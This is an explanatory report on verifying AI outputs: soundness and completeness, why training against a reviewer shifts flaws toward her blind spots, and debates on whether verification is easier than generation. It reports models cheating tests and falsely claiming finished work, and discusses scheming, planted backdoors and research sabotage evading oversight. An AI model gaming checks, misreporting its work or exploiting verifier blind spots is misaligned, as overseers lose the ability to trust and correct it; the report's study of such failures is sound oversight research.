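# Soundness versus completeness in verifying AI outputs

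## What it means for a verifier to be complete and to be sound

Verifying an AI output means deciding whether to accept it, such as whether to merge code, act on an analysis or believe a proof. The verifier is whatever makes that decision, which could be a person, another model, a test suite or a formal proof checker. It can fail by rejecting a correct output or by accepting a flawed one, and theoretical computer science treats these failures separately. Roughly speaking, a verifier is complete if there is a way for correct work to be accepted, and sound if it rejects flawed work. The distinction matters because people who want to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves often rely on the idea that verifying is easier than generating. How far they can rely on it depends on which failure they are concerned about and on how much optimization went into getting the output accepted.

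### Four outcomes of a code review

Suppose a programmer asks a language model for a function that removes duplicate entries from a customer list and leaves the rest in order. The model is the generator, and a colleague who reads the function before it goes into the product is the verifier. The specification states what the function should do. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) defines a specification as a condition that each input-output pair either satisfies or violates. The function is correct if it satisfies the condition on every input.

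"Correct" here means correct by the specification, so any guarantee about a verifier is only as good as the specification. If the specification requires only that no entry appear twice, a function that always returns an empty list is correct, and checking more carefully against that specification won't reveal the problem. *Grading the Graders* (2026) traces every verification failure in its catalogue to what the verifier was checking against rather than to the verifier's judgement. One verifier got all 42 of its unit cases right but was still no use, because the language model under test had given it the wrong subproblems. Formal proof has the same limit, because Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, can confirm that each step follows even when a language model has written the wrong statement to prove.

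Now let the model write 100 such functions, 60 of them correct. Its solve rate, p, is 0.6. The reviewer's decisions might come out like this:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 60 correct functions | 54 | 6 |
| 40 flawed functions | 10 | 30 |

Her true acceptance rate, c, is the share of correct functions that she accepts, which is 54 out of 60, or 0.9. Her false acceptance rate, f, is the share of flawed functions that she accepts, which is 10 out of 40, or 0.25. Her rejection rate, r, is the share of flawed functions that she rejects, which is 1 − f, or 0.75.

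A user of the code will probably care about the share of accepted functions that are correct, which is 54 out of 64, or 84%. But this share depends on the generator's skill as well as the reviewer's. If the same reviewer checked functions from a weaker model with a solve rate of 0.2, and c and f stayed the same, she would accept 18 correct functions and 20 flawed ones, so fewer than half of the accepted functions would work. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) reports a figure of this kind. One language model defended its answers to graduate-level science questions while a smaller model challenged them, and 84.2% of the answers that the smaller model accepted without revision were right. That figure is useful to someone who plans to use the answers, but it does not give c or r.

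### The definitions from interactive proofs

The exact meanings of completeness and soundness come from *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (1985). Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff wanted to define proof in a way that covered what a lecturer can explain in class while taking questions, as well as what can be written in a book. Their prover has unlimited computing power. Their verifier can toss coins but must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the claim. The two exchange messages, and then the verifier accepts or rejects.

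In the form that Arora and Barak (2007), in *Computational Complexity*, give for students, a verifier V has to meet two conditions:

- **Completeness.** For every true claim there is some prover P such that V, talking to P, accepts with probability at least 2/3.
- **Soundness.** For every false claim and every prover P\*, V, talking to P\*, accepts with probability at most 1/3.

The soundness error is the maximum probability that the verifier accepts a false claim, here 1/3. The completeness error is the maximum probability that it rejects an honest proof of a true claim, also 1/3 here. Both probabilities are over the verifier's own coin tosses. When the verifier checks an AI output, the claim is that this output meets the specification, and the prover is the generator together with whatever it offers in support.

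Under these conditions, a verifier that rejects a claim has not shown the claim to be false, and nobody is required to show that it is.

The textbook can allow an error as high as 1/3 because repetition shrinks it. The 1985 paper set a much stricter limit, requiring an error below 1/n^k for every k once the length n of the claim is large enough. Arora and Barak illustrate the effect of repetition with a woman who says she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. A sceptic pours one of each out of her sight, tosses a coin to decide which goes on the left, and asks her to say which is which. If she cannot taste the difference, she is right half the time, and her chance of being right 50 times running is 1 in 2^50, less than one in a thousand trillion. If she can taste the difference, she passes every round, so extra rounds do not make her more likely to fail.

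If an honest prover sometimes makes mistakes and one failed round means rejection, adding rounds improves soundness but reduces completeness. Suppose an honest prover passes each round with probability 0.99 and a false claim passes with probability 0.9. After 30 rounds, the false claim survives only about 4% of the time, but the true one survives just 74% of the time. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) builds its account of human review around this tension.

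Running the whole protocol many times and taking the majority result reduces both kinds of error, as Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) remark in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*. If both errors start at exactly 1/3, the chance that the majority is wrong is 21% after 5 runs, 5.6% after 21 runs and about 0.03% after 101, for true and false claims alike. Working protocols have a much lower soundness error. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) ran theirs with a soundness error of 2^−40, about one in a trillion.

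These calculations hold only if each run uses fresh randomness. A fixed test suite returns the same verdict on every run. A reviewer who doesn't know that the same name can reach the database in two encodings will miss the resulting bug however often she rereads the function. Sedoc and colleagues give the ideal soundness error as q^T, for T rounds that each let a false claim through with probability q, but they don't claim that their own experiment achieves it. Their verifier is a language model that may miss a flawed argument whenever the subject is near the limit of its competence, and it isn't clear that more rounds would help with that.

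### Some prover, and every prover

The two conditions look like mirror images, and they are not. Completeness says that *some* prover can succeed. Soundness says that *no* prover can.

A reviewer who rejects every function longer than 50 lines can be complete even if her c is low. If 40 of the 60 correct functions in the collection are longer than that, her c is at most 1/3. Completeness requires that an honest generator with a correct answer has a way to get it accepted, which still allows her to reject correct but unreadable work. The generator has a way if each task those long functions solve also has a short solution that she would accept. If the claim is about one particular long function, a shorter rewrite is a different claim, so the generator instead needs a better explanation of the original that she will accept.

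Conversely, a reviewer might accept 59 of the 60 correct functions but still be incomplete, because the remaining task has a faulty test that no correct function can pass.

A verifier can be almost perfectly complete and still accept only some of the true claims that a model tries to prove to it. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark of 100 tasks, each a true claim that a language model had to prove to a formal verifier. The verifiers had a completeness error of at most 10^−10. On average over three runs, GPT-5.6 Sol got 62 of the claims accepted, and GPT-5.6 Terra 41. The acceptance rate for true claims largely measured the prover, because the verifiers were the same for both models, which differed in their ability to find a proof and deliver it in the required form within the time limit.

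*How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* treats the proof assistant Rocq in the same way. The model's chance of producing a proof that Rocq's checker accepts is zero if the claim is false. If the claim is true, the chance is between 0 and 1, depending on the claim and the model.

Soundness is much stricter, because it has to hold for any generator, including one that has worked out what the verifier misses. Suppose the reviewer rejects 9,900 of 10,000 flawed functions, so that r is 0.99, and the 100 she accepts all have the encoding bug. If a second generator makes this mistake every time, she will accept every flawed function it writes, and f will be 1 on its outputs. The reviewer has not changed, but her r described only the first collection. Goldreich (2008), in *Probabilistic Proof Systems*, ties the need for soundness against any generator to the reason for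 having proofs, since a verifier who trusted the prover would not need one.

A deterministic verifier's soundness error on a given task is 1 if any flawed output can pass and 0 if none can. For example, a fixed suite of 200 tests will pass a function that stores the 200 expected answers in a lookup table and returns nonsense on every other input. The suite's soundness error is therefore 1, even though it may have an excellent r on functions that people wrote in good faith.

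Soundness also differs from r in that it covers every false claim separately, with no averaging over tasks. Zhang and colleagues show what it takes to earn such a guarantee in an ordinary setting. A language model has drawn up a conference schedule and says that it contains no conflicts. Before any discussion, the organiser writes out the full list of J requirements: this speaker is free at this hour, these two sessions do not overlap. She then draws requirements at random and checks each against fixed records. If the schedule has a conflict, each draw exposes it with probability at least 1/J, and nothing the model says can alter this, because it controls neither the list nor the draw. (They also allow for an organiser who misreads a record now and then, which weakens the bound.)

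With 100 requirements and a single conflict, the organiser needs 459 random draws to bring the chance of wrongful acceptance down to 1%, so she would do better to read the whole list. If a typical bad schedule broke ten requirements, 44 draws would be enough, and a test on typical bad schedules would make her spot checks look very effective. But an adversarial generator would leave only one conflict in a bad schedule.

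A soundness guarantee need not cover every conceivable prover. Guan and colleagues prove soundness only against provers that the verifier can rewind, which means returning an AI model to a saved earlier state so that it has no memory of later questions. The guarantee does not cover a cheating model with access to outside storage that the verifier does not rewind. This restriction seems reasonable, since whoever runs the model can often control its machine, and checking then requires considerably fewer resources. But a claim of soundness should specify the class of generators it covers. The rate f is the special case in which that class is a single generator and the result is averaged over outputs already collected from it.

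### Where "verification is easier than generation" comes from

Logicians use the same two words for systems of axioms and derivation rules. A system is sound if it proves only true statements, and complete if it can prove every true statement of the relevant kind. As before, completeness requires only one proof of each true statement, while soundness rules out every derivation of a false one. These definitions don't involve randomness or time limits. Goldreich notes that for some sets of truths, no reasonable proof system is both sound and complete, which is one way of reading Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

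Limiting the time allowed for checking such written proofs leads to NP, the class of problems associated with the belief that verifying is easier than generating. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where each "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, deciding whether a road map has a round trip that visits every town exactly once is in NP. Anyone can check a proposed route by following it, but nobody knows a fast general method for finding one. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, and therefore that some problems cannot be solved quickly even though their certificates can be checked quickly.

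The formal definition shows what this takes for granted. A problem L is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checker V such that

x ∈ L ⇔ there is a short w with V(x, w) = 1.

Here x is the instance (the map) and w is the certificate (the route). The left-to-right direction of the formula is completeness, which means that every true claim has a certificate that V accepts. Soundness is the right-to-left direction, so if V accepts at least one certificate for a claim, the claim is true. This holds without error, no matter who wrote w. A problem is in NP only if it has a checker like this.

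So the conjecture that P differs from NP is about problems that already have a fast, complete and perfectly sound verifier. If it is true, solutions to some of these problems are still hard to find, but that gives no reason to think a new task will come with such a verifier. Allowing interaction and a small soundness error extends the range of checkable problems far beyond what NP is expected to contain, but these problems also qualify by having a sound verifier. Outside that range, an answer can be harder to check than to produce. Writing a program that halts is trivial, but no algorithm can tell for every program whether it halts. Nobody, including the reviewer with her r of 0.99, has shown whether "this code has no security holes" falls inside or outside that range.

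## Why average reliability may not be enough for oversight

People who oversee an AI system act on the outputs they accept. They merge accepted code, or deploy a model after accepting a report that it is safe, and they discard what they reject. The flaws that do harm are therefore in the outputs they accept. A natural way to predict how many flawed outputs they will accept is to measure their rejection rate r on a collection of flawed outputs and assume they will reject future ones at about the same rate.

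This assumption fails if training rewards the generator for outputs the overseers accept. Training then makes the flaws they catch rarer, but it rewards outputs with flaws they miss as much as correct ones. A growing share of the remaining flawed outputs therefore have flaws the overseers can't detect, so the original r overstates the overseers' protection.

### How training against a reviewer changes her error rate

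Take the reviewer who checks functions for a customer list, and suppose that the flawed functions come in three kinds (the numbers are invented):

| Kind of flaw | Share of flawed functions | How often she accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes on ordinary input | 50% | 2% |
| Gives wrong results on unusual input | 40% | 30% |
| Mishandles text encodings | 10% | 90% |

Overall she accepts 22% of the flawed functions, so r is 0.78. Suppose each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of output, correct or flawed, by a factor proportional to how often she accepts it. After one round she accepts 53% of the flawed functions, and after two rounds 71%, even though her judgement of any particular function hasn't changed. With more rounds, the figure approaches 90%, her acceptance rate for encoding bugs.

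More generally, if kind k makes up a share q_k of the flawed outputs and she accepts it with probability f_k, her average false acceptance rate is f = Σ q_k f_k. One round of training multiplies each share by f_k and rescales, so the new average is

Σ q_k f_k² / Σ q_k f_k = f + Var(f_k) / f,

where Var(f_k) is the variance of her acceptance rate across the flawed outputs. The average rises unless she is equally good at spotting every kind of flaw. After many rounds it approaches her acceptance rate for the flaw she is worst at, among those the generator ever produces. If that flaw was rare to begin with, the starting value of f puts almost no limit on how high this rate can be.

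The same training also favours correct functions, which she accepts 90% of the time. If 60% of all functions are correct at the start, the flawed share of what she accepts falls from 14% to 8.8% after one round and 7.1% after two. The code's users are better off than before, even though r has fallen sharply. But the flawed share never falls below 6.25%, because she accepts encoding bugs as often as correct code, so training doesn't change the ratio between them. If she accepted encoding bugs 95% of the time, perhaps because the buggy version is shorter and easier to read, they would slowly displace the correct functions and outnumber them after about 50 rounds.

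So a falling rejection rate does not by itself mean more harm. The harm depends on how much damage each remaining flaw does, and on whether anything besides the reviewer would reveal it.

### A generator with no intent to deceive

The generator in this example needs no goals and no knowledge that a reviewer exists. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about a plan for AI agents to gradually take over alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Each generation of agents gathers evidence about whether the next is safe to deploy. This evidence leads to an "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning that it isn't covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be catastrophically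 wrong even assuming that the agents doing the research are not scheming.

Their argument rests on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear evaluation criteria and which people judge with systematic errors. For example, a researcher may have to decide how much an honesty test on today's model reveals about a more capable one. Nobody can settle the question by testing the stronger model where it could do serious harm. If the people who rate the agents' answers share a mistaken view, training on their ratings teaches the agents that view. Any errors the agents still make will resemble the ones people overlook.

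Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make mistakes that no human colleague would make and that reviewers are not used to looking for. An agent testing a model might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that current models often pass off failure as success. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models produce flawed work that looks finished, without needing a long-term plan, but not that training has moved the errors to where reviewers miss them. Bowkis and colleagues grant that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Their claim that errors will get harder to spot relies on reasoning like that in the example above.

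Human researchers also want their reviewers' approval, so this is partly a difference of degree. In science this has mostly been manageable because later work exposes earlier mistakes. Physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium thought to carry light, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research can't safely rely on later correction, because an overoptimistic assessment could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the error.

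Even if reviewers correctly judge how reliable each paper is, they can misjudge a conclusion that several papers share. Suppose ten papers each conclude that the next model is safe, and each has a one in ten chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, and could be wrong only if that theory is wrong, the chance is one in ten. An overseer who acts on the shared conclusion therefore needs to know how the papers' errors are related, as well as how reliable each paper is.

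### Leike's case that evaluation is easier than generation

The plan that Bowkis and colleagues criticise draws on one that Jan Leike defended in 2022, when he worked on alignment at OpenAI. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many domains, and probably in alignment research too. If so, people can leave most of the research to AI systems and spend their time judging the results.

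Besides the formal problems in NP, he gives examples from ordinary life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Employers judge their staff in a small fraction of the time the staff spend working. Most of these examples are about recognising good work when it is there. A shopper needs to find one good phone, so it doesn't matter to her if she misjudges some of the others.

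In one of Leike's examples, by contrast, shoppers can't tell whether a nutritional supplement contains what the label claims, because testing it takes expensive laboratory equipment. He notes that such markets often fill up with poor products. Supplement makers earn money when customers accept their claims, whether or not the claims are true, so they look a lot like a generator that has adapted to a verifier's blind spot.

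Leike's most detailed evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, which had separate committees review the same papers. By his estimate, writing a paper takes over 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12 hours in total, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5% of the time, so a short review does detect something real about a paper. But agreement is weak evidence of soundness, because committees can agree by overlooking the same flaw. Leike himself concludes only that evaluating whether a paper should get into NeurIPS is easier than writing one that does.

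He also argues that if people couldn't evaluate alignment research, human researchers would be in trouble too, because someone who solved the problem couldn't convince anybody else. This is a good reason to hope for completeness, meaning that correct work can win acceptance. It gives less support for soundness, because a researcher who believes in her own proposal may be mistaken, but she hasn't searched for the proposal most likely to fool her readers.

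Leike grants that verifying is harder than generating in some cases. It is easier to write your own signature than to tell whether a squiggle is really yours. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog or compute its hash (a short fingerprint of the data), but very hard to tell from the result that it came from a picture of a dog. In these cases the generator has something the verifier lacks. If the generator hands over the picture, anyone can compute the hash and compare. This suggests that overseers should ask for supporting evidence along with an output, though they still have to judge the evidence.

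He also says that outputs from adversarial generators may be much harder to evaluate. For instance, someone who controls only the random numbers in a training run can plant a backdoor in the resulting model. A reviewer who didn't know of this attack would miss it in code a malicious AI wrote. And if the reviewer can only read the code because it might be dangerous to run, he thinks writing a new version might be easier than finding a hidden flaw in the old one.

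### Wentworth and Christiano on programs that halt

In a post called *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth rejects the general principle that verifying is easier than generating. His example is the halting problem, where it is trivial to write a program that halts but impossible in general to verify whether a given program halts. He thinks people's contrary intuition comes from problems in NP, where solutions are easy to check by definition.

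Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, replied in the comments that the intuition comes from everyday life. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing it, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. He thought the halting example showed only that borderline cases are hard to judge. If he asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.000001 inches, he can ask for a taller pile. Likewise, if he asks for a program that halts and can't tell whether the one he gets does, he can reject it.

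Sending work back is a reasonable policy, and completeness allows it. A commenter gave the example of HTML, which is hard to check for harmful content. Most websites therefore don't let users submit HTML and instead offer a simpler format, in which users can still say nearly everything they want.

Wentworth answered that the halting example is about more than borderline cases. In his view, verification gets hard when the verifier has to work for any input, because an adversary can then choose the input. Asking again does not help much against an adversary who looks for programs that seem clear to the reviewer but are wrong. He added that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. If missing a problem meant a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review.

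Christiano replied that under such a rule nobody would be competent to write papers either. He argued that for delegating work to AI, it is enough that fraud has a "meaningful probability of being caught".

How well a given chance of detection discourages flaws depends on the penalty and on the kind of flaw. Suppose training gives an accepted output one point and takes L points away for a rejected one. A flaw that passes with probability f_k then earns f_k − L(1 − f_k) on average, which is positive only if f_k is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 9, a flaw has to pass more than 90% of the time to earn a positive average score, so a moderate chance of detection is enough to discourage most flaws. But a flaw that the reviewer never notices still earns a full point, however high the penalty is. Heavy penalties also lower the average score of correct work, because the reviewer sometimes rejects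 it by mistake. If the reviewer accepts correct work 90% of the time, that work earns 0.9 − 9 × 0.1 = 0 on average, and the generator does just as well by submitting nothing.

On security, Christiano agreed that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a vulnerability, because the defender has to cover every part of it while the attacker needs only one weak spot. But a correct claim to have found a vulnerability is usually easy to check, and overseers will have AI systems to help look for them. He asked for examples of software vulnerabilities that stay hard to verify even after someone has pointed them out.

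A third commenter accepted that a specific problem is usually easy to confirm, but said it is much harder to verify that there are none. An overseer can ask an AI system for a problem, fix it and ask again. When the system stops reporting problems, she still needs a reason to believe that none are left.

### Confirming a reported flaw and finding every flaw

In this exchange, Christiano's claim is about confirming a reported flaw and the third commenter's is about finding every flaw, so both can be true. An input that breaks the code is a certificate, which anyone can check, that the code has a vulnerability. The claim that the code has no vulnerability covers every possible input, and in general no short certificate is known for it. An overseer who accepts the code is relying on the claim that it has no vulnerability.

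A simple calculation shows how much the first task contributes to the second. Suppose that the reviewer gets help from a critic, an AI model that looks for flaws, and that she accepts a function unless the critic reports a flaw and she confirms it. Let d be the probability that the critic finds a flaw in a flawed function, and v the probability that she confirms a correct report. Her false acceptance rate is then

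f = 1 − d·v.

If v is 0.99 and d is 0.7, she accepts about 31% of the flawed functions. Making her perfect at confirming reports would reduce this only to 30%, because nearly all of these errors come from flaws the critic didn't find. d is also an average, so a generator rewarded for getting past both of them will produce more of the flaws that the critic misses. Repeatedly reporting flaws, fixing them and asking the critic again has a similar effect even without training, since the flaws left at the end are the ones the critic failed to report.

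Most of the evidence in the thread concerns v. Christiano had looked at some entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. One commenter objected that people would mostly fail to notice flaws they can't confirm, so the lack of known examples proves little. The commenter offered jury trials as indirect evidence, because juries often can't tell which lawyer's argument is faulty. (Another commenter thought that juries might be unreliable for other reasons, such as poor instructions from the court.) Christiano answered that in software the matter can be settled, because someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can carry out the attack. This seems right for software, but a critic who says that an honesty test won't generalise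 to a stronger model can't give such a demonstration.

In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike acknowledges that a person can verify a bug that an assistant reports but "might not find all the problems in the code base". He says that evaluation with an assistant's help is still easier than generation if the assistant is perfect at finding the bugs. How good assistants are is an empirical question, which he proposes to study by planting flaws in answers and seeing whether people find them.

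In the later post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Christiano believes verification is generally "easy", and says that this would make delegation to AI viable. "Easy" is a stronger claim than "easier than generation". Finding the flaws in a large program may take a tenth as much work as writing it and still be more than any reviewer can manage. Oversight needs verification to be good enough for the decision at hand, and being easier than generation does not guarantee that.

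### When averages are good enough

How reliable oversight must be depends largely on what a single accepted flaw can do. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two settings. The aim is good average performance in low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic, and avoiding the worst failures in high-stakes settings, where catastrophic outcomes are possible.

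Christiano has given a more exact definition of low stakes, which Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, adopt. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can cost, and k the delay before developers can retrain the system on what happened. A setting is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with the total value at stake. Given a perfect training objective, retraining during use can then keep the total loss over T decisions, compared with an aligned system, to the order of

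ρk√T.

This bound only doubles when the number of decisions quadruples, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. The system may behave badly for a while when circumstances change, but the developers collect new data and correct it before much goes wrong.

The condition about a perfect objective matters because, if the verifier provides the training signal and never detects encoding bugs, retraining will not remove them. Buhl and colleagues allow for an imperfect objective by adding a term of order ρε′T, where ε′ is the share of mistakes that remains after training. This term grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so the average loss no longer goes to zero. Average reliability is then enough only if the remaining mistakes do little harm even when nobody corrects them.

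On this basis, Buhl and colleagues build a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their hypothetical system is an AI agent that does research in an offline datacentre and is trained using debate, in which a second AI system attacks the first one's answers before a judge. They argue that this training could keep the agent's error rate below some ε, and that the setting can tolerate this many errors. Since nobody can tell where the training signal fails, they treat each error as if it had the worst possible effect, and argue that sabotaging the research would take more bad actions than an error rate below ε allows.

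Whether this works depends on how the errors cluster. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per job, one action in 1,000 is bad on average, and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If the errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one job is about one in nine million. But if the agent behaves perfectly in 999 jobs out of 1,000 and badly throughout the other one, the average is the same and the chance of sabotage in a given job is one in 1,000. Buhl and colleagues propose resetting the datacentre between jobs so that errors can't build up across jobs. They acknowledge that copies of the same model might still coordinate without communicating.

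They also say that their argument fails in high-stakes settings, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be low-stakes. The warning by Bowkis and colleagues, who include three of the same authors, helps show where low stakes end and high stakes begin. One bad paper among thousands may do little damage. But the decision to deploy a new model based on those papers could be irreversible, and a good average across them is not enough to justify it.

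### The cost of rejecting too much

An overseer could respond to high stakes by rejecting anything doubtful. Whether this pays depends on how much an accepted flaw costs compared with the value of accepted correct work. If B is the value of an accepted correct output and H the harm from an accepted flawed one, the average value per output is

p·c·B − (1 − p)·f·H.

The reviewer from the beginning of the report had a c of 0.9 and an f of 0.25, while a stricter colleague has a c of 0.5 and an f of 0.05. With a solve rate of 0.6, the first is worth 0.54B − 0.10H per output and the second 0.30B − 0.02H. The stricter reviewer is better only if an accepted flaw does more than three times as much harm as an accepted correct output does good. A catastrophic flaw clearly does that much harm, but a typo in an internal tool probably doesn't.

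If generating functions takes little time and compute, the team can make up for lost work by asking for more. The stricter reviewer needs about 3.3 functions on average for each correct one she accepts, compared with about 1.9 for the first reviewer, but the flawed share of accepted functions falls from 16% to 6%. This share depends on the ratio of f to c, so strictness that halves both doubles the number of attempts without reducing the share.

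Berry (2026), in *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Imprecision?*, argues for tolerating false alarms from tools that search the documents of a critical computer system for something very rare, because missing one of the rare items matters much more than flagging harmless ones. The same reasoning applies to a verifier that looks for rare but dangerous flaws, as long as someone can review the alarms.

A protocol can also be safe because it often declines to answer. In the version of debate that Buhl and colleagues consider, a question gets no answer if small changes in the estimated probabilities would alter the result. They point out that declining doesn't lead to false outputs, but that the protocol is not very useful if it declines a large share of the questions people care about.

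People may also stop using a verifier that rejects too many correct outputs. Suppose a check catches 90% of flawed functions and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones, and a team runs it on 1,000 correct functions and 10 flawed ones. It flags 50 correct functions and 9 flawed ones. A team under time pressure then has a reason to skip the check or approve flagged code without reading it. If half of the flawed functions bypass the check, it catches only 45% of all flawed functions, and the team would be safer with a check that caught 70% and that everyone was willing to use.

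## How the gap between generating and verifying is calculated, and when its sign changes

Researchers who ask whether a model verifies better than it generates usually answer with a number they call a gap, but they calculate it differently. Some subtract the solve rate from the verifier's accuracy, and some measure how much the outputs improve when the verifier filters them. One group uses the name for a quantity that shrinks as verification improves. The choice matters because the simplest version can be positive for a verifier that accepts three quarters of flawed outputs and negative for one that accepts 1% of them.

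### Accuracy minus solve rate

The simplest measure of the gap is the share of outputs the verifier judges correctly minus the share that were correct to begin with. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) defines it this way for a language model that checks its own answers to factual questions. It averages over facts and weights the model's verification accuracy on correct and wrong answers by how often the model gives each. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison on competition mathematics. For each solution, it compares the share of steps that human experts marked correct with the share on which the model's own verdict matched the experts', and verification usually scored higher.

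With a solve rate p, a true acceptance rate c and a rejection rate r, the verifier is right about pc + (1 − p)r of all outputs, and subtracting p gives

accuracy gap = (1 − p)r − p(1 − c).

(The algebra here and the examples based on it are illustrations and come from neither paper.) The first term is the share of all outputs that are flawed and rejected, and the second is the share that are correct and rejected. In a batch of 1,000 outputs, the gap is therefore the number of flawed outputs the verifier rejects minus the number of correct outputs it rejects, all divided by 1,000.

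A verifier that accepts every output has accuracy p, the share of outputs that are correct, so its accuracy gap is zero. The gap therefore compares a verifier's accuracy with that of one that accepts everything. The difficulty of solving the task affects this comparison only through p.

If the verifier never rejects correct work, c is 1 and the gap is (1 − p)r, which is positive if the verifier catches any flaws. Suppose a check only confirms that a program compiles, and it rejects 5% of flawed programs and no correct ones. Its gap is positive at every solve rate below 1, even though it accepts 95% of flawed programs. Conversely, a verifier that never accepts a flawed output but rejects 12% of correct ones has a gap of 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.12 = −0.008 when p is 0.9. The sign of the gap therefore doesn't indicate whether a verifier is sound.

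If c is below 1, the gap is positive when

r / (1 − c) > p / (1 − p).

The right-hand side is the odds that an output is correct, which are 1 at a solve rate of 50%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. As the generator improves, there are fewer flaws to catch and more correct outputs to reject by mistake. If c and r stay fixed, the gap therefore becomes negative once the generator is good enough, unless the verifier never rejects correct outputs.

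At low solve rates, the gap instead overstates the verifier's ability. A verifier that rejects everything has a gap of 1 − 2p, where p is the generator's solve rate, so it gets +0.8 on a task that the generator solves 10% of the time. Tossing a coin for each output gives +0.4 on the same task. A positive gap on a very hard benchmark may therefore reflect only that most answers were wrong.

Davidson and colleagues correct for this in a second definition, for the case where a user proposes candidate answers to the model. They subtract the accuracy of always guessing the likelier verdict from the verifier's accuracy. If 90% of candidates are correct, a useful verifier has to be right more than 90% of the time, and the same holds if 90% are wrong. A verifier therefore gets no credit for rejecting everything. The correction doesn't change the result for a sound verifier that rejects some correct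 work at high solve rates, because the likelier verdict is then "correct" and the same amount is subtracted as in the first definition.

### Two verifiers at a solve rate of 90%

In a hypothetical example, a generator is right 90% of the time and two verifiers check its outputs. Verifier A accepts 98% of correct outputs (c = 0.98) but catches only 25% of flawed ones (r = 0.25). Verifier B accepts only 80% of correct outputs (c = 0.80) but catches 99% of flawed ones (r = 0.99).

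A generator produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are correct and 100 are flawed, so its accuracy is 0.900. Verifier A rejects 25 flawed outputs and 18 correct ones, so its accuracy is 0.907 and its gap is +0.007. Verifier B rejects 99 flawed outputs and 180 correct ones, so its accuracy is 0.819 and its gap is −0.081. By this measure, verifying is easier than generating for A and harder for B, even though A accepts 75 flawed outputs and B accepts only one.

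The verdict also depends on the generator. If c and r stay the same, the gaps change with the solve rate as follows:

| Solve rate | Gap for A | Gap for B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.115 | +0.395 |
| 80% | +0.034 | +0.038 |
| 90% | +0.007 | −0.081 |
| 95% | −0.007 | −0.141 |

B's gap is larger than A's up to a solve rate of about 80%, and smaller above that. B's gap turns negative at 83% and A's at 93%. Someone who tested both verifiers on a weak model and then on a strong one would report that B had gone from much better than A to much worse, although neither verifier had changed.

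Real verifiers can err more often by accepting wrong answers or by rejecting right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifiers that supply training rewards, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. It also cites AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), which accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. By the formula above, the accuracy gap turns negative at a solve rate of about 80% for the language model and 71% for AceMath-7B-RM. The two sets of error rates aren't strictly comparable, because researchers made the wrong answers in the AceMath test by corrupting correct ones.

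### The gain from filtering

A developer who can sample many outputs may not mind losing some correct ones, as long as what remains is better. Accordingly, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as the average quality of a model's outputs after reweighting them by a verifier's scores, minus the average quality before. The weights can be smooth, as in reinforcement learning, or 1 for outputs scoring above a threshold and 0 for the rest. In most of their experiments, Song and colleagues use the threshold, sample 128 answers per question and have the model score its own answers.

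For a verifier that accepts or rejects, with false acceptance rate f = 1 − r, the gain on a given question is

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f) − p = p(1 − p)(c − f) / (pc + (1 − p)f).

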